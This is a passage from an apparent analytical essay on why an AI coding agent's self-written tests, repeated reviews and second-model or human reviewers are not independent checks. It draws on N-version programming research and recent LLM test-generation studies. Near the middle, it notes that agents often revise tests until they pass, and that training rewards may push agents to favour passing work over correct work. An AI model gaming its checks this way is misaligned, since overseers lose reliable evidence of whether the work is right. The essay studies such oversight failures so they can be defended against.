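The risk is 377 in 10,000, or 0.0377. The product of the averages is too low because most of the errors that reach the reviewer are shared ones, which she is bad at catching. Shared errors make up 30 percent of the errors the agent makes, but about 80 percent (570 of 710) of those that get past its check. She therefore misses 53 percent of the errors that reach her (377 of 710), compared with the 35.5 percent she would miss if she saw every error the agent made.

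With only two kinds of error, the covariance is easy to calculate. It is the share of one kind times the share of the other, times the difference in c between them, times the difference in d:

0.30 × 0.70 × (0.95 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.0625

Multiplying this covariance by the inherent risk of 0.20 gives 0.0125, the gap between 0.0252 and 0.0377. The covariance disappears if either the check or the reviewer is equally good at catching both kinds of error, so a team doesn't have to fix both. If it can lower the reviewer's miss rate on shared errors to her rate on ordinary ones, the risk falls to 0.0178, even though the agent's check misses as many shared errors as before.

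Altogether the risk is seven and a half times the original estimate of 0.005. In this example the wrong averages account for more of the difference than the missing covariance, but with other numbers the covariance could account for more.

### How far wrong the product can be

A team can set an upper limit on the audit risk even if it knows nothing about how c and d are related. Both are probabilities, so neither can exceed 1, and c × d can't exceed either of them. The audit risk is therefore at most the inherent risk times the smaller of the two average miss rates.

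In the example the ceiling is 0.20 × 0.355 = 0.071, nearly twice the actual risk. But two checks that each miss 35.5 percent of errors might never miss the same one, and then the risk would be zero. The averages alone allow any figure between 0 and 0.071, and the product, 0.0252, is correct only if the covariance is zero. The ceiling also holds only if the averages are right. If the team used its original 10 percent for the check, it would calculate a ceiling of 0.02, and the actual risk would be well above that.

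The true risk can be at most the product multiplied by one over the larger of the two miss rates. When both miss rates are 35.5 percent, the true risk can be up to 2.8 times the product. When both are 1 percent, it can be up to 100 times the product. So assuming independence can cause the largest relative error when both checks have very low miss rates.

Nuclear engineers face this problem because they protect reactors with several highly reliable safety systems. They call it a common-cause failure when several components fail directly from one shared cause. Zio (2025) gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant as an example, and teaches that engineers must quantify such failures to avoid "gross underestimation of risk". He distinguishes them from cascading failures, in which one component's failure puts more load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States.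 The agent and the engineer could both misread a vague contract, which would be a common-cause failure. The agent could also falsely report success and make the engineer less careful, which is closer to a cascading failure.

The simplest correction for common causes is the beta factor, usually defined as the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the method, it assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group, and it neglects the chance that several fail independently. Suppose that each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands, and that beta is 10 percent. Then both fail together once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two failure rates would give once in 10,000. (These numbers are also invented.)

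In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the beta factor method to digital control systems with redundant software components. In their account, a common-cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism through which that cause affects several components. By analogy, the agent's misreading of the contract would be the shared cause, and the conversation in which it writes both the code and the test would be the coupling mechanism.

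A beta factor can also overstate the risk. If the check and the reviewer in the invented example missed every shared error, the risk would be 0.20 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.25) = 0.0635. The actual risk is 0.0377, because the check catches a few shared errors and the reviewer catches 40 percent of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has acknowledged that uncertainties in its own modelling could in some cases lead it to overestimate common-cause failures. Still, if a team has only a guess at how frequent shared errors are, assuming that the check and the reviewer miss them all is a simple way to be cautious.

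### Repeating the same check

Running an agent's review again costs little, so a team might try to lower control risk by asking for five reviews and rejecting the work if any of them finds an error. If every review independently missed 10 percent of errors, all five would miss only 0.1⁵ of them, or 0.001 percent. With the shared errors in the example, they miss

0.70 × 0.10⁵ + 0.30 × 0.95⁵ = 0.232

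or about 23 percent. One review misses 35.5 percent, two miss 27.8 percent and three miss 25.8 percent. By the third review hardly any ordinary errors remain, and each further review finds only one in twenty of the shared errors still there.

Even 23 percent may be too low, because it is correct only if each review has a new 5 percent chance of noticing a given shared error. The agent might instead notice the same 5 percent of these errors every time and never notice the rest. Five reviews would then miss 95 percent of them, just as one review would, and the overall miss rate would be 28.5 percent. A team would have to repeat the review on the same errors to find out which is true.

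Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating a check can never do better than independence predicts. For two runs, the share of errors that both miss exceeds the predicted share by the variance of c, which measures how much c differs from error to error. The prediction is exact only if every error is equally hard to find, and they were certain that no real method meets this condition. They compared this to diminishing returns. A check soon finds most of what it can, and then it makes sense to switch to a different one.

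Taking a majority vote among the five reviews would cause fewer false alarms than rejecting the work on a single objection, but it would miss more errors. A shared error gets through if at least three of the five reviews miss it, which happens 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a single review. The vote catches nearly all ordinary errors, but the occasional review that catches a shared one is usually outvoted.

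### Why separately written programs fail together

Much of this mathematics comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This can make software much more reliable if the versions fail independently, and early supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

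Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why working separately doesn't make programmers' failures independent. If the share of programmers whose version would fail varies from one input to another, two versions picked at random will fail together more often than independence predicts, and the excess is again the variance of that share. They illustrated this with two coins that are tossed under the same condition but are otherwise independent. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that independence predicts.

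The effect is small for the coins but can be very large for reliable software. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a program whose versions all work on about 99 percent of inputs. On any other input, at most a tenth of the versions fail. A single version then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the system below one failure in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen with the assumed distribution. They had to invent the distribution because hardly any data existed, so the result shows only what is possible. But the example does show that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence, because the effect depends on how unevenly failures are spread over the inputs.

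They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, because the chance of identical wrong answers probably varies with the input. A single beta factor for an agent's work would have the same weakness. They found that on inputs where more than half of programmers fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as in the vote among five reviews.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct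 answers, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. Based on the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs if failures were independent. In fact, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed on each of two inputs. One of the Irvine programs failed on 97 inputs. A Virginia program that failed on only 0.23 percent of all inputs failed on 94 of those 97.

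About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from an unclear specification.

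They offered two possible explanations for the large share of common faults. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone. Or compilers and tests may be good at catching one-off mistakes, so that the remaining faults are mostly typical human misconceptions. The second explanation applies to the invented example, where the check raises the proportion of shared errors from 30 to 80 percent.

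Programs could fail together without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson said in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. This puzzled them until they looked at what the programs were computing on the inputs where they failed together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. If different mistakes can also make an agent's code and tests fail together, comparing those mistakes would not reveal all of the dependence.

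Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a roughly 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001, by the same calculation that gives the 127. Multiplying the risks would therefore have understated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process with classroom programmers, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also considered the problem too small, since its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. In their own six-version project, only one pair of faults was identical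 among the 82 removed before acceptance. They believed a disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

Knight and Leveson answered that their students had tested the programs before submitting them, and that the programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. Both projects were small by industrial standards. Avizienis's longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults was irrelevant, because a vote fails whenever most versions are wrong on the same input, whatever the reason. None of the UCLA studies had tested for statistical independence.

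The best evidence on the question came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers used a method closely related to UCLA's, and the team included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics. Failures in this experiment were also not independent. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

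The critics reasonably argued that a better process might reduce the correlation, but nobody had run a controlled comparison to find out. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result was for one application and might not extend to others, so the tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold for an agent. As late as 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called fault correlation a debatable topic; Michael Lyu had been one of the critics. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

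The method has recently attracted new interest. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started generating many versions from one specification.

In the reply, Knight and Leveson suspected that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who write the test data are likely to make them too. They cited a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing of eight programs was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. In these cases the testers and the programmers could at least be different people, whereas an agent that writes its own checks fills both roles.

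### When the product is too high

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so what one team finds difficult may be easy for the other. The excess of joint failures is then a covariance rather than a variance, so it can fall below zero, and two versions could fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues later admitted that this might be unlikely in practice for separately written programs, but they found it more plausible for different ways of checking a single program.

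They had data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The researchers trained half of 88 computer science students to check code by reading it and the other half to test it by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each looked for eight faults in each of two programs. The researchers had planted the faults, basing them on real ones found at signalling contractors. Either method could in principle detect all of them.

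| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In the second program the product was too high because the two groups tended to miss different faults. Ninety-four percent of the testers missed one fault, compared with 15 percent of the checkers. Eighty-one percent of the checkers missed another, compared with 28 percent of the testers. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so the product was slightly too low. One checker and one tester still did better than two checkers or two testers, so different checks can be worth combining even when their failures are positively correlated.

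Some of the faults involved labels for sections of track, which engineers had to work out from layout plans. In the field, engineers made mistakes both when writing these labels and when checking someone else's. The student checkers missed 70 percent of these faults, but the testers missed only 29 percent. A second person reading the labels had the same difficulty as the first, while running the program exposed many of the mistakes. For the other faults, the checkers missed 33 percent and the testers missed 55 percent.

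Littlewood and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if a team has no reason to prefer two runs of one check to two runs of another, one run of each is better than two runs of either. If one check is much worse than the other, that condition doesn't hold, and repeating the better check may be the best use of the effort, even when the covariance between the two is negative.

The evidence for negative dependence is thin because it comes from sixteen planted faults and student participants. The figures for combined checks are also calculated from how often each group missed each fault. No checker saw a tester's results, so nobody could become careless after reading that the tests had passed. The two methods had not been independent at the contractors' sites, which was one reason for moving the experiment to a laboratory.

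## How an agent's mistake carries over into its own tests

The students in the railway experiment looked for faults that other people had planted, whereas an agent often has to find its own. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), an account of software development with agents, cites a finding that 10 percent of practitioners who generate code with AI hand quality assurance back to the AI that wrote the code. A mistake can get from the agent's code into its tests in several ways, which a small example helps to distinguish.

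### One boundary error, from the task to a passing test

Suppose the billing task includes the rule that a payment is late if it arrives more than thirty days after the customer receives the invoice. The agent writes a function that takes the number of days and returns true for a late payment:

```
def is_late(days):
    return days >= 30
```

The function is wrong on exactly one input. A payment on day 30 is still on time, but the function treats it as late, because the agent wrote "greater than or equal to" where the rule needs "greater than". The agent then writes three tests:

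```
assert not is_late(10)
assert is_late(45)
assert is_late(30)
```

All three tests pass. The first two would also pass on a correct function, since neither covers day 30. The third covers day 30, but its expected result is wrong. A test's expected result is called the test oracle, and here the oracle contains the same error as the code. If the agent had written `assert not is_late(30)`, the test would have failed and revealed the bug.

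The agent may have misread "more than thirty days" as "thirty days or more" and used that misreading in both the code and the tests. Or it may have understood the rule, written the wrong comparison by accident, and then taken the expected result from its own code. The second mistake is easier to catch if the team asks for the tests in a fresh context, meaning a new session in which the model sees the task description but not the earlier work or conversation. The model can't see the faulty code, so the new tests will probably be right. A fresh context helps much less with a misreading, because the same model reads the same sentence again.

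### Missing the same thing twice

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied tests written by a model that had not seen the code. They wrote short task descriptions for small Python functions and left out some of the rules, as real descriptions often do. For example, the description of a function that keeps a number between two limits might omit the rule that the function should reject a lower limit above the upper one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 drafts for eight such tasks, and a set of hidden tests showed that 30 were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote its own tests under several conditions.

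| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The same, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The same, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The same, with an instruction to try invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The description and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The description and the full rules as a list | 30 |

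A model that knew the rules could catch the bugs without much difficulty. A test writer without the rules overlooked the same cases as the programmer. Telling it to try edge cases helped with the obvious ones. Its tests then caught a page number below 1 in all six drafts with that bug, but caught the reversed limits in only two of six.

For these drafts, the tests in the first row were uninformative, the kind of test Johnstone warned auditors about. None of the tests' 228 expected results was wrong, so the sound drafts passed, but all 30 faulty ones passed too. The probability that a draft was faulty was therefore 30 out of 48, or 62.5 percent, both before and after it passed.

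A wrong guess about a missing rule can also lead the model to repair the code incorrectly. In one task, the function had to write a length of time as text and leave out units that are zero, so one hour should appear as "1h". The test writer worked without this rule, and its tests required "1h 0m 0s". The tests correctly rejected the faulty drafts, but the model then changed the code to produce the wrong answer. None of these drafts ended up correct.

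Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks that would show this kind of failure, so their results are weak evidence of how common it is. On eight well-specified algorithmic tasks, they found no bugs in the models' 45 valid submissions. But the effect also appeared on six tasks whose rules came from published standards, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN, rather than from the researchers. Tests based on those rules caught every bug, while tests that only aimed at edge cases caught 32 percent. The pattern held when one model wrote the code, wrote the tests and made the repairs. Tests written from the short description caught 5 of 18 faulty drafts with GPT-5.3-codex and 7 of 24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

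### When the tests follow the code

The agent usually sees its code when it writes the tests. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eleven models a task description together with either correct or incorrect code. When the code was correct, 73.9 percent of the models' tests had the right expected result, compared with 47.1 percent when it was incorrect.

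*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) gives an example in which a model had to judge whether an assertion was correct. The assertion expected the largest possible integer, and the model rejected it on the ground that the method was "expected to return -2". The model had mistaken the faulty code's output, −2, for the intended result.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects an agent's ability to catch faults. They had five models each write ten solutions to every problem in three public Python collections: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974 mostly introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 more realistic problems that draw on 139 libraries). They then ran the solutions against the reference tests that come with the problems, and kept the programs that ran without crashing, gave at least one wrong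 answer and failed no more than half of the tests. If several programs remained for a problem, they used the one that failed the fewest tests.

The researchers then asked the models for tests in two main ways. In one, the model worked in a fresh context with only the task description. In the other, it was asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the request for the code and the faulty program, as if the model had just written it. They counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not change a test's expected result after seeing the test fail.

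Tests from the fresh context detected about 25 percent of the faults, and tests from the shared session about 14 percent. The researchers also gave a new session both the description and the faulty code, either without further instructions or with one of three sets of instructions. In the first, the model summarised the code in words before writing tests. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned step by step about what the program should do. In the third, self-verification, it wrote the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the description alone.

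| Model | Code shown | Code summarised first | Chain-of-thought | Self-verification | Same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Mean of the five | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

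Every model did worse in every column, and all the differences were statistically significant. Prompting the models to reason more did not close the gap, and chain-of-thought widened it for GPT-4.1 mini.

(The averages in the paper do not all agree. The 14 and 25 percent in its abstract are 11 points apart, its text gives a gap of 11.7 points, and the five models' gaps average 12.7. Weighting the models by their number of faulty programs might explain this. The text also gives 13.4 points for chain-of-thought, where the models' figures average 14.4. The conclusion is the same with any of these numbers.)

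Once a model had the code, it seemed to make little use of the description. Removing the description lowered detection by another 1.9 points on average, and the drop was not significant for any model. Tests based on vaguer or badly formatted versions of the MBPP descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more than tests based on the description and the code together.

Warning the model about its mistake might not help much either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts in the context make a model more likely to make similar errors in its later reasoning, even with an explicit signal that the drafts are wrong. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context reduced the effect but did not remove it.

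More encouragingly, Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code reduced the accuracy of a model's tests by 8.5 points when the model had written the code itself, compared with 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. But accuracy here is the share of tests with the right expected result, so it doesn't show how many bugs those tests would catch.

The data on bugs from Huang and colleagues conflict more clearly with the findings of Konstantinou and colleagues. Given only the description, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet caught 86 to 89 percent of the faulty programs, averaged over the study's three problem collections. Adding the faulty code changed this by about three points at most, and Claude 3 Sonnet improved. The large losses came from weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. One likely reason the two studies differ is that Huang and colleagues picked their faulty programs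 at random, so many were easy to catch. A test suite needs only one good test to catch an easy fault, even if the code has misled the model on several other tests.

### Why coverage and test counts gave no warning

Teams often judge tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In the late-payment example, a test of any number of days runs the function's only line, so coverage can reach 100 percent without a test of day 30. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests' expected results are right.

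In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average coverage was above 95 percent in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and method. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fault detection was 10.6 points lower for tests from the shared session than for tests from the fresh context. A team that looked only at average coverage would have missed this drop, because coverage was 97.4 percent in the shared session and 97.3 percent in the fresh context.

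The number of tests was also a poor guide to how many faults they detected. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions alone and 78 percent more, 7,789, under self-verification. But the larger set's fault detection rate was 7.6 percentage points lower.

To catch a fault, a test has to reach it, which means using an input on which the faulty program gives a wrong answer, and then state the right answer. Konstantinou and colleagues counted the two steps separately. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often reached the fewest. The researchers think it likely that the tests that followed the code often used a suitable input but stated the wrong result, like the third test of `is_late`. They did not check the stated results directly, so this explanation is unproven.

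Other evidence also suggests that the mistakes are mostly in the tests' expected results. When GPT-4 worked from a description and incorrect code, Huang and colleagues traced 97.9 percent of its incorrect tests to the oracle (the expected result) and only 2.1 percent to the input. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) ran tests written by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 and found that failed assertions made up 64 percent of all errors.

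Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied larger programs. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects, and introduced faults by making small alterations to the code. They kept only faults that each project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one.

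| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes only if the fault is there | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes with or without the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails with or without the fault | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Most tests gave the same result on the faulty and correct versions. Of those that didn't, about four in five or more supported the fault, passing on the faulty version and failing on the correct one. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the generated test required that error. A developer who later fixed the bug would see the test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong. After later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that had supported a fault still did.

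The method makes this result partly inevitable. The model revised each test up to six times until it passed on the faulty code, as common test-generation tools do, and this eliminated most tests that might have revealed a fault. The model also had no separate description of what the code should do. The study therefore shows what happens when a model treats existing code as correct, and an agent with a clear task description may catch more faults. But many agents also revise their tests until everything passes. Training can make the problem worse, because rewarding an agent for passing checks may lead it to favour work that passes over work that is right.

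### How to read the miss rates

Detection rates of 14 and 25 percent mean miss rates of 86 and 75 percent. Neither miss rate is a sound estimate of the control risk for a team's own agent, because the researchers removed the easy faults and then chose the hardest remaining program for each problem. An agent's ordinary errors include many that crash the program immediately. The researchers also used mostly small or older models.

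The gap of about 11 points is more useful, because the faults were the same in both conditions and only the context differed. The shared session caught 44 percent fewer faults than a fresh context, but it missed only about 15 percent more, 86 in every hundred instead of 75. If everything else stayed the same, the audit risk from such faults would also rise by about 15 percent, whereas the error in the invented example was more than sevenfold. The increase is small because most of the control risk from faults this hard is present even in a fresh context.

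Those remaining 75 percent have at least two causes. The model may misread the task again, or the fault may be hard to find. Since tests from the fresh context often reached the fewest faults, many of the misses were probably cases where no test tried the right input. But a missing input doesn't fully separate the two causes, because a model that never thought of reversed limits while writing the code is also unlikely to test them.

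Plain difficulty accounts for some of it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested fifteen current agents on finding and fixing bugs in interactive software, with up to eight hours for each task. The agents were not checking code they had just written. The best one, Grok 4.6 running in Cursor, succeeded on 59 percent of the 200 tasks, and nine of the fifteen succeeded on fewer than half. The agents rarely broke working features, and nearly all their failures were on the bug itself.

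The covariance formula depends only on how often a check misses an error, but a team that wants to lower the miss rate also needs to know why. A fresh context helps if the agent copied its expected results from faulty code, but it can't supply a rule that the task description leaves out.

### Asking the same model again

A model can also repeat a mistake that did not come from the conversation. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models science and trivia questions. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, they called it a self-consistent error.

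The researchers compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. As a model improves, it may therefore repeat a growing share of its remaining mistakes.

Checks that look for disagreement between answers fail on self-consistent errors. One common method samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Tan and colleagues scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the science questions, the method scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

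The example of five repeated reviews didn't show whether an agent has a new chance to notice a shared error in each review or overlooks the same errors every time. Fifteen identical answers can't fully settle this, because a model that repeats its mistake 95 percent of the time would still give 15 identical answers in 46 percent of cases (0.95¹⁵). Another model may not share the mistaken belief, as discussed in the next section.

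Unlike an answer to a factual question, code can be run to see what it does, but running it doesn't correct a false belief about what it *should* do. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, a function converted positive column numbers into the letters that a spreadsheet uses. Three separately written sets of tests all tried column 0, which the rules did not cover, and all three expected an error, but the reference function returned an empty string. For another group of tasks, eight separately written sets of edge-case tests combined still caught far fewer bugs than tests based on the rules.

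### Whether stronger agents escape the problem

Frontier models write better code than most of the models in these experiments, but their checks aren't necessarily better. Huang and colleagues tested eleven models and found no strong correlation between how well a model wrote code and how easily incorrect code misled it when it wrote tests. All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is an open question whether the 11-point gap would shrink with the strongest agents of 2026.

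Strong agents may not use their tests as checks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six strong models tried to resolve reported problems in real software projects. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files, yet it resolved nearly as many problems as the best model. The test files that the models did write contained many more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. Printing can help an agent understand a program, but a print statement has no oracle, so it can't fail because a value is wrong. An engineer who reads that an agent "ran its tests" therefore needs to know whether they contained any assertions.

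Haeri and Ghelichi also compared three programmers of increasing strength, each of which wrote 24 drafts. Sonnet 4.6 again wrote the tests, working from the short description and the instruction to try edge cases.

| Programmer | Faulty drafts, out of 24 | Caught by the tests | Missed by the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 9 |

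Opus, the strongest programmer, made the fewest errors, but more of its errors got past the tests than any other model's. It had probably already handled the cases a test writer would think of, leaving those that both it and the test writer overlooked. The numbers are small and the tasks were designed to have hidden rules, so the exact rates mean little.

Multiplying can go wrong when a team changes models. Suppose a team has measured the tests on Haiku's drafts, where they miss 4 of 15 faulty ones, or 27 percent. It then switches to Opus and updates only the inherent risk, to 11 out of 24. Multiplying the two rates gives a prediction that about 12 percent of drafts will contain an error the tests miss. The actual share was 9 out of 24, or 37.5 percent, about three times as high.

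## Whether a second model or a human reviewer is an independent check

A team that doesn't trust an agent to check its own work can ask a different model or a person to review it. Multiplying the risks then gives the right answer only if the reviewer catches the errors the agent missed as often as it catches errors in general. A model from another company was trained separately, but it may have learned from much of the same text. An engineer has a different background, but she may read the agent's summary before reading the code.

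### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

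On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random picks would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random picks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Either way, a team that compares two models' answers would miss an error that both models make.

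Using a different provider reduced the agreement only slightly. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture, which they could identify only on Hugging Face, added another 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. By their estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. A team that replaces both its agent and its reviewer with more accurate models from different companies may therefore get fewer errors but more agreement on those that remain.

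The researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They measured how far each model's ratings deviated from their own. For an average pair of models from different companies, these deviations had a correlation of about 0.65. This result is harder to interpret because there is no correct rating of a résumé, and the models may have shared a reasonable opinion that the researchers did not hold.

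Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades the others. They used the grader's own answers as the answer key, so it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, and in some cases it overrated models from its own provider by a wide margin. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

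### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. If two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will still agree on at least 81 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity with a formula that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

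CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of questions right, and every question has one right and four wrong options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of questions. Both would be wrong on 4 percent, and they would pick the same wrong option on a quarter of those, so chance agreement is 65 percent. If they actually agree on 79 percent, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

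CAPA rises when two models give the same wrong answers. It also rises when they tend to fail on the same questions, which the 60 percent figure doesn't measure. The audit formula needs to account for this overlap in failures too, because a reviewer that finds the agent's failures unusually difficult is more likely to miss them.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions in 14 fields. The judges accepted or rejected each answer without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a large Llama model. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model answered 51 percent correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

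When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score remained significant for every judge, at between 0.35 and 0.65, so similar models did not score higher only because they were more accurate. At equal accuracy, a higher score means the judge accepted more wrong answers, rejected fewer right ones, or both. Only accepting more wrong answers would raise audit risk, and the scores do not separate the two. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models improve, and Kim's group found the same with a different measure.

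### Whether models prefer their own work

Several early studies reported that models rate their own answers above those of other models. The models may be biased, or their answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing a model's score for its own answer with a trusted judgment of the same answer.

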